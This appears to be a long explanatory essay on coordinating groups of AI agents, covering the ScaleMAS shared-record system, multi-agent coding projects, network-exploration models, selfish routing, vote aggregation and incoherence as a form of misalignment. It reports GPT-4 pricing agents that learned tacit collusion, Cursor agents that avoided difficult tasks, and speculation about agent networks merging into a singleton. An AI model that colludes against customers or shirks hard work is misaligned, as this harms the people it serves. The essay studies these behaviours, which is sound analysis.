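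The strongest evidence for decentralised networks so far comes from ScaleMAS, a system that Qi, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and Harvard published in October 2026. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, they argue that most groups scale badly because each agent has to read more as the group grows. Peers each receive messages from all the others, and an orchestrator receives a report from every worker. ScaleMAS agents affect each other only through a shared record, not through messages. They work at their own pace, with identical instructions and no assigned roles.

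An agent can publish a message to the record about work it has finished, citing the earlier messages it used. It can also search for messages by content or open them by number. A search returns at most eight messages, however many agents are writing, and doesn't reveal who wrote them. Because agents publish their finished work, one that crashes loses only what it hadn't finished, and a new agent can catch up by searching.

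The system also has to decide which eight messages to return. Each message m has a weight s<sub>m</sub>, which starts at zero. When another message cites it, the weight moves 30% of the way towards one, and at every step all weights shrink by 2%. For a search q, the system ranks the messages that match by

s<sub>m</sub> + Rel(q, m) / (the highest Rel for any message),

where Rel measures how well the wording of the message matches the search. Two citations in quick succession give a message a weight of about 0.51, and this halves after about 34 steps without another citation. Messages that other agents build on therefore rise to the top without anyone having to judge their quality.

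This arrangement is much closer to a loosely coupled network than the peer agents in Kim and colleagues' study are. It still has a central record that holds all the published information, like the order book of a stock exchange, but each agent reads only a small part of it and makes its own decisions.

### What ScaleMAS achieved

Qi and colleagues tested ScaleMAS on web research, mathematical proofs, software repair and a task they designed, finding contradictions they had inserted into software manuals. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, going from one agent to sixteen raised success from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research, from 24% to 56% on proofs and from 4.1% to 29.4% on contradictions. With Claude 5 Sonnet, going from one agent to eight raised the share of contradictions found in a harder version of the contradiction task from 10.6% to 57.5%.

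ScaleMAS also did better than other groups of agents that used about as much computation. On web research with Qwen, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 60.0% using about 20 million tokens per question, while sixteen agents that all read one shared text scored 26.0% using a similar number of tokens. On software repair, four ScaleMAS agents did as well as eight agents that had no contact with each other, and used about half as many tokens.

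With 128 agents, the largest group size, ScaleMAS found 50.9% of the contradictions, and its score rose with every doubling of the group. Groups that debated or shared one text never found more than 7%. On proofs, ScaleMAS made most of its progress by 16 agents and then levelled off just below 60%, presumably because the remaining problems were too hard for any number of copies of the model.

Absent agents did surprisingly little damage to a group without a coordinator. In one test, each agent had a fixed chance of missing each step. When agents missed 80% of the steps, a group of eight still solved 22% of the proofs, compared with 2% for a lone agent. A system with a coordinator lost more than half its score when agents missed only 20% of the steps, because nothing could proceed without the coordinator. A backup coordinator, which the experiment did not include, could reduce this weakness.

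Agents also divided the work without being told to. In one run on the Docker manuals, an agent noted at the second step that an installer had shrunk from 960 MB to 400 MB. More than 200 steps later, another agent read that it had shrunk to 720 MB, searched the record, found the note and reported the contradiction. In web research tasks, the share of correct answers that relied on a document only another agent had opened rose from 9% with two agents to 24% with eight.

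### How much of the gain comes from sharing?

Qi and colleagues separated the benefits of keeping a record from those of sharing it. The table shows results for four Qwen agents that shared a record, four that each had a private one, and four that had none.

| | Web research | Proofs | Software repair | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Private records | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
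| No record | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

On web research, about half the improvement came from agents reading their own notes, which a single agent can also do. One agent with notes scored 38.1%, the same as four agents without them. The other half came from sharing between agents, which accounted for more than half of the improvement on proofs and software repair.

ScaleMAS depended heavily on how it ranked messages. When Qi and colleagues removed the citation weights and ranked messages only by wording, eight agents' score on web research fell from 60.0% to 40.8%, hardly better than one agent's. A shared record is evidently of little use if agents can't find the good parts of it. The success of ScaleMAS therefore supports a particular way of filtering information, and other decentralised networks may not do nearly as well.

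The scoring also favours large groups. On web research, proofs and software repair, a problem counts as solved if any agent's answer is right, so a group of sixteen has up to sixteen chances. This is fair for proofs, because a program can check which one is valid, but someone with sixteen different answers to a research question would still have to choose. On contradictions, false reports carried no penalty. Groups of the same size without contact had the same advantage, so the benefit of sharing is real, but the figures probably overstate how steeply success rises with group size. Accepting any agent's right answer may also disadvantage the system with a coordinator, since the coordinator submits one answer for everyone.

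Qi and colleagues didn't test a single agent with the whole group's budget. A lone Qwen agent doing web research took 304 turns on average, with a limit of 300 actions, so in many runs it was probably still working when it reached the limit. An agent with eight times the limit and a private record might have narrowed the gap. ScaleMAS is therefore good evidence that a network without a centre can beat other kinds of group, including some with a centre, but weaker evidence that such a network beats one agent with equal resources.

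### Large projects

Benchmark tasks rarely take more than a few hours, but companies have used groups of agents on projects that take days or weeks. The best documented early case is the research system that Anthropic described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the research and assigns parts of it to other agents, which search in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test.

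Anthropic reported that an orchestrated group of agents outperformed a single agent, but their token budgets weren't equal. Such groups used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. On a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the group's gain may therefore come from more searching, which was possible because each worker had its own context. Anthropic thought at the time that most programming was less suitable for such groups because its parts depend too much on each other.

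Within a year, developers were using large groups of agents for programming anyway. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the software company Cursor described first trying agents of equal status, which locked a shared file while choosing tasks from it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

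Cursor switched to a hierarchy. Planners study the code and create tasks, workers complete them without coordinating, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Such a group wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor compared the hierarchy with its own earlier attempts but not with a single agent, and the number of lines is a poor measure of the browser's quality. The result is still a useful counterexample to ScaleMAS, because agents of equal status with a shared file did badly until some agents took charge of planning.

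In the July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, one engineer directed the agents through about 50 workflows and finished in 11 days. Nobody repeated the port with a single agent, so the benefit of using many is unknown. A port also has an advantage over most software projects, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

Anthropic's C compiler, from February 2026, had the least central direction of these projects. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions a computer can run. The researcher Nicholas Carlini started 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same code without an orchestrator. Each agent picked the next problem that seemed worth solving and claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder. After nearly 2,000 sessions, costing about $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of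 the operating system. This project also had no single-agent run for comparison.

The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass, because each could work on a different one. Compiling the kernel was a single large test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. The agents again had feedback on separate parts of the problem, as the burglars do when they hear the clicks of Simon's faulty safe.

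## Does weaker contact between agents help a group search?

Loose coupling saves messages and waiting, and it may also help a group search. Agents that communicate less copy each other less, so the group tries more options. But good ideas also spread more slowly, and whether the variety is worth the delay depends on the problem. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and from experiments with people.

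### Stuck on a lower peak

Suppose two agents each have a copy of a machine whose dial has nine settings. The output at settings 1 to 9 is 2, 5, 7, 4, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10. Researchers call such a set of outcomes a landscape, and this one has a low peak at setting 3 and a high one at setting 9. At each step, an agent copies the other's setting if that setting gives a higher output than its own. Otherwise, it turns its dial by one setting if that raises the output.

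Agent A starts at setting 2 and agent B at setting 6. The table shows their outputs when they are always in contact and when they make contact only after step 3.

| Step | Constant contact (A, B) | Late contact (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| 1 | 7, 5 | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 7, 7 | 7, 6 |
| 3 | 7, 7 | 7, 10 |
| 4 | 7, 7 | 10, 10 |

With constant contact, the pair does slightly better for two steps and then gets stuck, because B gives up a poor setting that was on the way to the best one. Without any contact, A would stay at 7. Timing also matters, because if the agents made contact after step 2, B, with an output of 6, would copy A's 7 and never reach 10.

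An agent with one dial could try every setting. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated a problem too large for that. Each solution was a set of 20 yes-or-no choices, about a million combinations in all, and the value of each choice depended on five others. A hundred agents followed much the same rule as A and B. When every agent could see every other, the group improved quickly and then stopped. The group was slower but ended with better solutions when the agents were arranged in a line and saw only their immediate neighbours.

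### Giving up on the better treatment

Contact can also stop a group from collecting the evidence it needs. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both happen to get a result that has a probability of 0.4 if it is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Without contact, the fourth researcher would still put the probability at about 0.56 and keep testing the new treatment. If all four see both results, every estimate falls below 0.5 and they all stop testing it.

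A researcher who hears both results multiplies the odds on the new treatment by (0.4/0.6)<sup>2</sup>, or 4/9. The most optimistic researcher's confidence in it drops from 0.66 to 0.46, and the others end up lower, so all four choose the old treatment. They already understand that treatment well, and working on it teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her confidence would have dropped only to about 0.56, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

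Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. In a cycle, where each researcher hears from two others, the group settled on the better treatment more often than in a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone, but it took much longer. He then tested every possible network of six researchers. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks each lacked at most three of the links in a complete network.

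In these simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated them with other numbers. For ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank with larger groups and more trials per round. With 100 researchers, the cycle was right in every run and the complete network in 99.12% of them, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

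In the model, weaker contact helps only on hard problems, where the options are close and evidence is scarce. It probably wouldn't help AI agents that can run thousands of quick tests, but it could help a group choosing between two lines of research where each trial takes a month.

Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that withholding data is an odd way to deal with a shortage of data. Researchers could instead share everything and agree to keep testing both options, or demand more evidence before they drop one. A related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse, supports this. The cycle did better when agents did so 5% of the time, and the complete network did better when they did so 35% of the time. Weak contact seems to substitute for a willingness to explore, so agents that are willing to explore don't need it. Holman and Bruner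 found that well-connected groups also did better in a model where some agents only want to win the others over to their view.

### Experiments with people

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six people to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Each person had 72 trials. Certain combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which made better remedies and led to the next one. There were two such lines, A and B, and getting past the third ingredient of either line required the third ingredient of the other.

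In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each trial. The partly connected groups consisted of three pairs, and from the 36th trial a person occasionally moved from one pair to another. Half of the fully connected groups reached line A's third ingredient and one in three reached line B's, but none reached both. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups reached both, and all seven then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they found their best remedy after only 35 trials. By then, anyone who switched to the other line would have had to accept a worse remedy for a while.

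Five partly connected groups failed. In three, all the pairs happened to take the same line. In the other two, the pairs started on different lines, but contact drew them onto one before the group had finished both. Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress required both lines, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such tasks are. It does show that people who can see a better solution tend to abandon their own, even when the group needs them to continue. The task also left out a drawback of isolation, which is that small groups of people lose skills when the few who have them leave. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, concluded that an intermediate level of fragmentation is best. Software can copy a skill exactly, so AI agents could probably tolerate more isolation than people can.

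The pairs in that experiment had only occasional contact. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied how often people had contact. Groups of three had 17 rounds to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Members saw each other's routes after every round, after every third round, or never. In a second set of trials, people could also reload their own best route with one click.

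| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Found the shortest route when they could reload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

The difference between 48.3% and 44.1% could be chance, but the groups with occasional contact also had better average routes than those with none, and their average was as good as in the groups with constant contact. The person with the best route in a group improved most in the rounds with contact, although no one else had a better route to copy. The others' routes were worse overall but contained good stretches that the leader had missed.

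The last column suggests a risk for AI agents, which usually keep a record of their best attempt. When people could reload their best attempt, they explored less, and the benefit of occasional contact disappeared. Such a record may not affect an agent the same way, but a developer who isolates agents to get variety should check that each one isn't just refining its first idea.

### When strong contact is better

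Closer contact helped in some experiments. Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a landscape with several peaks, and the groups whose networks spread information quickly did better. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. Mason and Watts's participants could move from any point on the landscape to any other in one step, so a group on a low peak could still jump to a higher one. Agent A could have done the same if it had been free to turn its dial straight from 3 to 9. But in the remedy task, nobody could jump to the third ingredient without the first two.

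Groups with slow networks won all 16 competitions to find better statistical models, on both their average and their best solution. The participants improved their models step by step and adopted another person's model only if it was better, which is close to the rule that trapped A and B.

The effect of weaker contact also depends on how agents use what they hear. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks are better when members adopt the most common solution, and slower networks are better when they copy the most successful member. One likely reason is that when members follow the majority, an early success can't spread until several of them have found it. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) distinguishes copying from collaboration, in which people combine their perspectives to find solutions that none of them would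 have found alone. In its model, groups that only copy often do worse than people working separately, and these groups do better in slow networks. Groups that mostly collaborate do best when they are highly connected.

Together, most of these results show that weak contact helps when agents copy whoever is ahead, can't easily leave a line of search once they have settled on it, and have enough time to make up for a slow start. If the deadline is close, a fully connected group may well do better on the same problem. In a later survey, Zollman (2025) concludes that no simple rule connects the shape of a network with what its members come to believe.

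### Are copies of one model different enough?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated these designs with language-model agents. The ScaleMAS results suggest that weaker contact may help, because agents that saw at most eight messages per search did far better than groups that all read one shared text. But those agents also had less to read, which could explain the gain even if they copied each other just as much.

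Weak contact preserves differences between agents but doesn't create them. If A and B had both started at setting 2, keeping them apart would have achieved nothing. Suppose m isolated agents each choose between two lines of search, and each picks the first with probability q. If they choose independently, they all pick the same one with probability

q<sup>m</sup> + (1 − q)<sup>m</sup>.

If three agents choose independently between two approaches, each picking the first with probability q, the chance that all three choose the same one is 25% when q = 0.5 and 73% when q = 0.9. The 25% happens to match the share of Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups in which all the pairs followed the same path. Ten copies of a model that favours one approach 99% of the time will all choose it in 90% of cases, and isolating them doesn't help in those cases.

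Copies of one model often share strong preferences, as their common errors in voting suggest. But the copies that wrote Anthropic's C compiler could look for different bugs once they had different files to compile, and ScaleMAS agents learned different things by opening different documents. Copies can therefore be varied enough, but mainly because they see different things. A developer who wants variety can give them different starting points, documents or instructions, or use different models, and then limit their contact to preserve that variety.

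### Variety arranged by a centre

A central controller could order all of these remedies. It could divide its agents into isolated groups, let each group pursue its own approach, and combine the results later. Bernstein and colleagues did something similar when they allowed contact every third round, on a schedule the participants didn't control.

A working example is AlphaStar, the Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. A program that trains only against its latest version can go in circles, learning to beat one strategy while forgetting how to beat another, as in rock, paper, scissors. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents. The main agents had to do well against the other members, including older versions of themselves. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league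 as a whole. An exploiter with a single trick could be a poor player overall and still be useful, because the main agents had to learn to counter it. Although the agents competed with each other, a single designer had set up the competition for one purpose.

A centre can also avoid duplicated work. If ten explorers each pick one of ten equally promising options at random, they will try on average

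10 × (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 6.5

different options, while a centre can assign one to each. It can also remember which options failed. Separate firms often repeat a failure that another firm has kept to itself.

The centre is weaker at judging what is worth trying. AlphaStar's designers didn't need to know in advance which strategies were promising, because every game ended with a clear result, but a new line of research may look like a failure for years. Suppose a good idea looks bad to any one judge 90% of the time. A centre with a single judge will reject it 90% of the time, however many agents it could have assigned to the idea. If 20 investors judge it independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Investors who all consult the same language model might be closer to one judge than to 20, because the advantage depends on their judging independently.

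The same flaw can affect every part of the centre's search at once. The centre's beliefs about the world determine what it measures, and the measurements then seem to confirm those beliefs. It could set aside some resources to test ideas at random, and would eventually reach even those it wrongly dismissed. But most ideas that look bad are bad. If one in a thousand is good, finding one at random will take about a thousand attempts.

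A better remedy is to use several judges with different standards and let each fund ideas that the others would reject. The centre must then give up some decision-making by not overruling them, but it could still keep a single goal. The result would be a team of the kind Marschak and Radner described. Keeping a single goal is harder if the judges also disagree about what counts as success, because the centre would then be experimenting with its own values, and its parts might not agree to reunite.

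Large companies seldom produce new businesses as well as the wider economy does, but this is weaker evidence against central direction than it seems, because much of the gap comes from conflicts of interest. A manager may block a new product that would take sales from an old one, and the company wants to keep the profits that would have motivated a founder. An AI system whose parts all shared one goal wouldn't have these conflicts. It would still need to leave some projects alone while they looked bad, without doing the same for every bad project.

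A capable central system could probably get most of the benefit of variety with less waste. It would miss ideas that all its judges reject for the same mistaken reason. These ideas are rare but can be very valuable.

### Would better communication end in a singleton?

A network might also gradually become a single centralised system without anyone taking control. As communication gets easier, an agent has less reason to do all its own thinking, because it can ask a specialist. The agents come to depend on each other and may in time act so much like parts of one system that an observer couldn't tell the difference. Specialisation wouldn't prevent this, since the cells of a body form one organism even though they are far more specialised than bacteria that live alone.

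If a singleton never broke up once formed, even a small risk of one forming would accumulate. At a constant 1% a year, the chance that one forms within a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. But the risk might fall over time. If it were 1/4 in the first period, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the network would have an even chance of lasting forever. A singleton could probably also break up, because distant parts that can change their own goals might end up with different ones.

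Local knowledge and exploration are two possible reasons to keep the agents loosely coupled. Local knowledge, which Hayek stressed, matters less as the links between agents carry more information, and communication delay alone is little reason for agents to have separate goals. Exploration is a more lasting reason if the central system's judges share blind spots.

However, a network doesn't keep its variety automatically. At the first step in the dial example, B gets 5 by copying A and only 4 by continuing alone, so copying is B's better choice at that moment, even though it means neither agent reaches the higher peak. As communication improves, each agent has more chances to copy, and the network may lose its variety long before it becomes a single system. The agents could prevent this by agreeing to ignore each other for a while, but each would be tempted to look, and someone might have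 to enforce the agreement.

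## What does a network pursue when each agent has its own goal?

An agent tempted to look at the others' results is much like a driver who joins a fast road and slows everyone else down. Researchers have used road traffic to work out how much a group can lose when each member pursues their own goal, and how much of that loss they would avoid if they cared about each other.

### Two roads

In an example that the economist Arthur Pigou gave in 1920, drivers can take either of two roads to the same town. The first always takes one hour, and the second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The second road is faster unless every driver is on it, so selfish drivers all end up there and need an hour each. The average journey time in hours is

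(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x<sup>2</sup>,

which is lowest when x is one half. The drivers on the second road then need only half an hour, those on the first still need an hour, and the average is 0.75 hours. Selfishness therefore makes the average journey 4/3 as long as it has to be.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this kind of ratio in 1999 to measure how much worse outcomes are without coordination, and Papadimitriou later named it the price of anarchy. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001), Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst case for any road network if the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. If delays can rise more steeply, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the second road takes x<sup>10</sup> hours, selfish drivers still need an hour each, but the best plan averages about 17 minutes.

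Adding a route to a network can also make every selfish agent worse off, which is known as Braess's paradox. Suppose drivers can choose between two routes, each made up of one road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 1.5 hours. Someone then builds a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both x-hour roads. An x-hour road never takes more than an hour, so every driver uses both, and each trip now takes two hours. A central controller could leave the shortcut unused. Selfish AI agents that share servers might likewise all become slower when a developer adds a connection.

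These are worst cases. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020) cite studies of real road networks in which the price of anarchy was close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. But they also proved that even a network of three roads can have a higher ratio at every level of traffic.

### How much concern for others helps

A driver who joins Pigou's second road slows down everyone else on it. Added up over all of them, the delay comes to x hours. Suppose each driver gives this delay a weight of b, where 0 is complete selfishness and 1 means caring about other people's time as much as one's own. The second road then counts as x + bx hours, and drivers use it until this equals the one hour on the first road. The share on the second road is therefore

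x = 1/(1 + b).

| Weight b | Share on the second road | Average journey | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 minutes | 0% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 55 minutes | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 47 minutes | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 47 minutes | 89% |

With b = 0.5, the average travel time is 7/9 of an hour, which recovers eight ninths of the loss. Drivers who care twice as much about others as about themselves do no better, because too many of them stay off the fast road.

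A little concern doesn't always help this much. If the first road takes 1.5 hours instead of one, drivers with b = 0.5 all take the second road, just as selfish drivers would, and need an hour each. The best plan would send a quarter of them the other way and average 15/16 of an hour, so their concern recovers nothing. This happens to be the worst case. *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* proves that if every driver's weight is at least b and delays are linear, the average journey is at most

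4 / (3 + 2b − b<sup>2</sup>)

times as long as necessary, which is 16/15 for b = 0.5. *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008) also gives a limit of 1/b for much steeper delays. Drivers with b = 0.5 can therefore take at most twice as long as necessary in cases where selfish drivers could take a hundred times as long.

A toll can replace concern for others. If each driver on the second road has to pay the equivalent of x hours, selfish drivers will choose as if b were 1. But someone has to know how much delay a driver causes, set the toll and collect it. Agents that already care about each other only need to know how much delay they cause.

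### When only some agents care

A mixture of altruistic and selfish agents can do worse than selfish agents alone. Suppose half of all vehicles are delivery vans, which can take road A or B, and half are cars, which can take road A or C. Road A takes 2x hours when a share x of all vehicles use it, while B always takes 1.9 hours and C one hour. If everyone is selfish, the vans take A, the cars take C, and every trip takes an hour.

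If the vans are fully altruistic, their drivers give the delay they cause others the same weight as their own travel time. A van on road A spends an hour there and delays others by a total of another hour, so its driver counts A as two hours and switches to B. As the vans leave, A becomes faster than C, so cars move to A until it takes an hour again. The cars save no time, each van's trip takes 54 minutes longer, and the average travel time rises to 1.45 hours. The vans have no reason to return, because A is as full as before.

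Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved that when delays rise linearly with traffic, altruists can make the average journey up to 1.5 times as long as it would be if everyone were selfish. This applies to networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, and the worst case occurs when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. The harm depends on which drivers can use which roads. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved that if every driver can use every route in such a network, adding altruists never makes the average journey longer.

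Directing the vans from a centre wouldn't necessarily help. A planner who treated the cars' routes as fixed would also send the vans to B. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) proved more generally that, under a common assumption about travel times, a fleet of altruistic vehicles that each choose their own route reaches the same outcome as a fleet with a central planner. Either a planner or the van drivers themselves would keep the vans on A if they could predict how the selfish car drivers would react.

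In these models, each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Groups of AI agents are often small, and in small groups altruism can make bad arrangements more stable. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, consider games with finitely many players and linear delays, where an arrangement is stable if no player wants to change their choice alone. The total delay in the worst stable arrangement can be 2.5 times the lowest possible if the players are selfish, and three times the lowest possible if they are fully altruistic. An altruist may refuse a change that would benefit itself because it would initially burden others, even if the change would be a step towards an arrangement that is better for everyone. However, altruism improves the guarantee for the best stable arrangement. Its total delay is at most twice the lowest possible if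 the players are selfish, and equals the lowest possible if they are fully altruistic.

The bad arrangements may not last. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) shows that in the worst stable arrangements, every agent is indifferent between its current choice and the one it would make in the best arrangement. A small incentive, or a suggestion that all the agents follow, might therefore be enough to make them switch.

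### Can the group have a view of its own?

Selfish drivers produce an average journey time that none of them is aiming for. A network might come closer to having a goal if its agents made decisions together, for example by voting. But voting doesn't guarantee this, even if each agent's preferences are consistent.

Suppose three agents agree to install a software patch only if it is both safe and needed.

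| | Is it safe? | Is it needed? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each agent's answers fit a rule linking the questions, but the majority's answers don't. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that changing the voting threshold or using a cleverer formula can't solve this in general. No procedure always gives complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all agents alike, and decides each question by applying the same voting rule to the votes on that question alone.

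A group can avoid the dilemma by giving up one of these conditions. If it votes only on whether the patch is safe and whether it is needed, and then applies the rule, it installs the patch even though two of the three agents are against it. If it votes only on the final decision, it doesn't install the patch, but it has no agreed reason for that decision. The same agents with the same views can therefore do opposite things, depending on a procedure that someone else may have chosen.

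The first procedure also gives agents a reason to lie. Agent 2 thinks the patch is safe but doesn't want it installed. If it claims the patch is unsafe, the vote on safety fails and the patch isn't installed.

Combining numerical estimates causes similar problems. Suppose three agents estimate the hours needed for each half of a job as 1 and 1, 1 and 5, and 5 and 1. The median estimate is one hour for each half but six hours for the whole job. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, studied when a group's judgments can be consistent, resistant to manipulation and accurate. They concluded that taking the median is imperfect but works reasonably well. With the median, an agent gains little by exaggerating. If five agents estimate 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 hours, and the last one changes its answer to 90, the average jumps from 4.6 to 20.8, while the median stays at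 4.

A group's preferences can be as inconsistent as its beliefs. List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with older results about preferences, the best known of which is Condorcet's paradox. Suppose one agent ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the group votes on one proposed switch at a time, it can go from X to Z, from Z to Y, and back to X, paying for every switch. No single ranking of the projects explains this behaviour, although each agent has one.

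### How separate goals can produce a joint one

Selfish agents can also come to act as if they had a common goal. Suppose two sellers each set a price every day. Each earns 5 if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other earns nothing. On any single day, each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

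Repetition can change this. Let δ be how much a seller values tomorrow's profit compared with today's, and suppose each seller keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price forever. A seller that undercuts gets 9 today and 2 every day after that, so undercutting doesn't pay if

5/(1 − δ) > 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

This holds when δ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Sellers that give enough weight to the future will keep prices high without any agreement, so their customers pay more.

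Software can learn to collude without anyone intending it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple programs learn prices by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and each learned only from its own profit. They ended up charging well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

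Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told GPT-4 agents to pursue long-run profit without mentioning collusion. The agents soon charged prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

The pair behaves as if it had a goal, because it restores the high price after a disturbance. But each agent still pursues only its own profit, so the high price is an instrumental goal for both. If they were certain never to interact again, δ would be zero and neither would have a reason to keep its price high.

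Sellers who cared about each other would find it easier to collude. If each seller gives the other's profit a weight of b, charging the high price is worth 5 + 5b and undercutting is worth 9. When b is above 0.8, neither seller undercuts the other even if they meet only once, so they no longer need the threat of a price war. This harms their customers, whom neither seller cares about, although the same concern shortens journeys for Pigou's drivers.

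### Are single systems any more coherent?

A single system, like a network, may lack a clear goal. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, so that no single goal describes their behaviour well. He asked one group of people to rank various animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent ones were generally ranked as less coherent. The rankings record impressions, however, and the people who made them may know more about the contradictions of a famous scientist than about those of an ant.

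Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea by measuring models' mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors, so the test isn't independent. They gave each model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. For example, if the right answer is 0 and a model always answers 3, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half, the error is also 9, but all from variance. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have low incoherence.

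The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Mistakes were more incoherent on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because long attempts at the same task were about as accurate as short ones but clearly more incoherent.

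Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Bias and variance both fell as these models got larger, but bias fell faster. The researchers think such models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

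Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's answers vary less. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, for example, incoherence rises from 33% to 67%. A model could also make inconsistent errors while pursuing a goal, just as a person trying to win at chess can make careless mistakes. Most of the tests had known right answers, so they measured how consistently the models failed at a set task. This is only indirect evidence about whether models have goals of their own. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, bias could dominate its errors as it becomes more capable.

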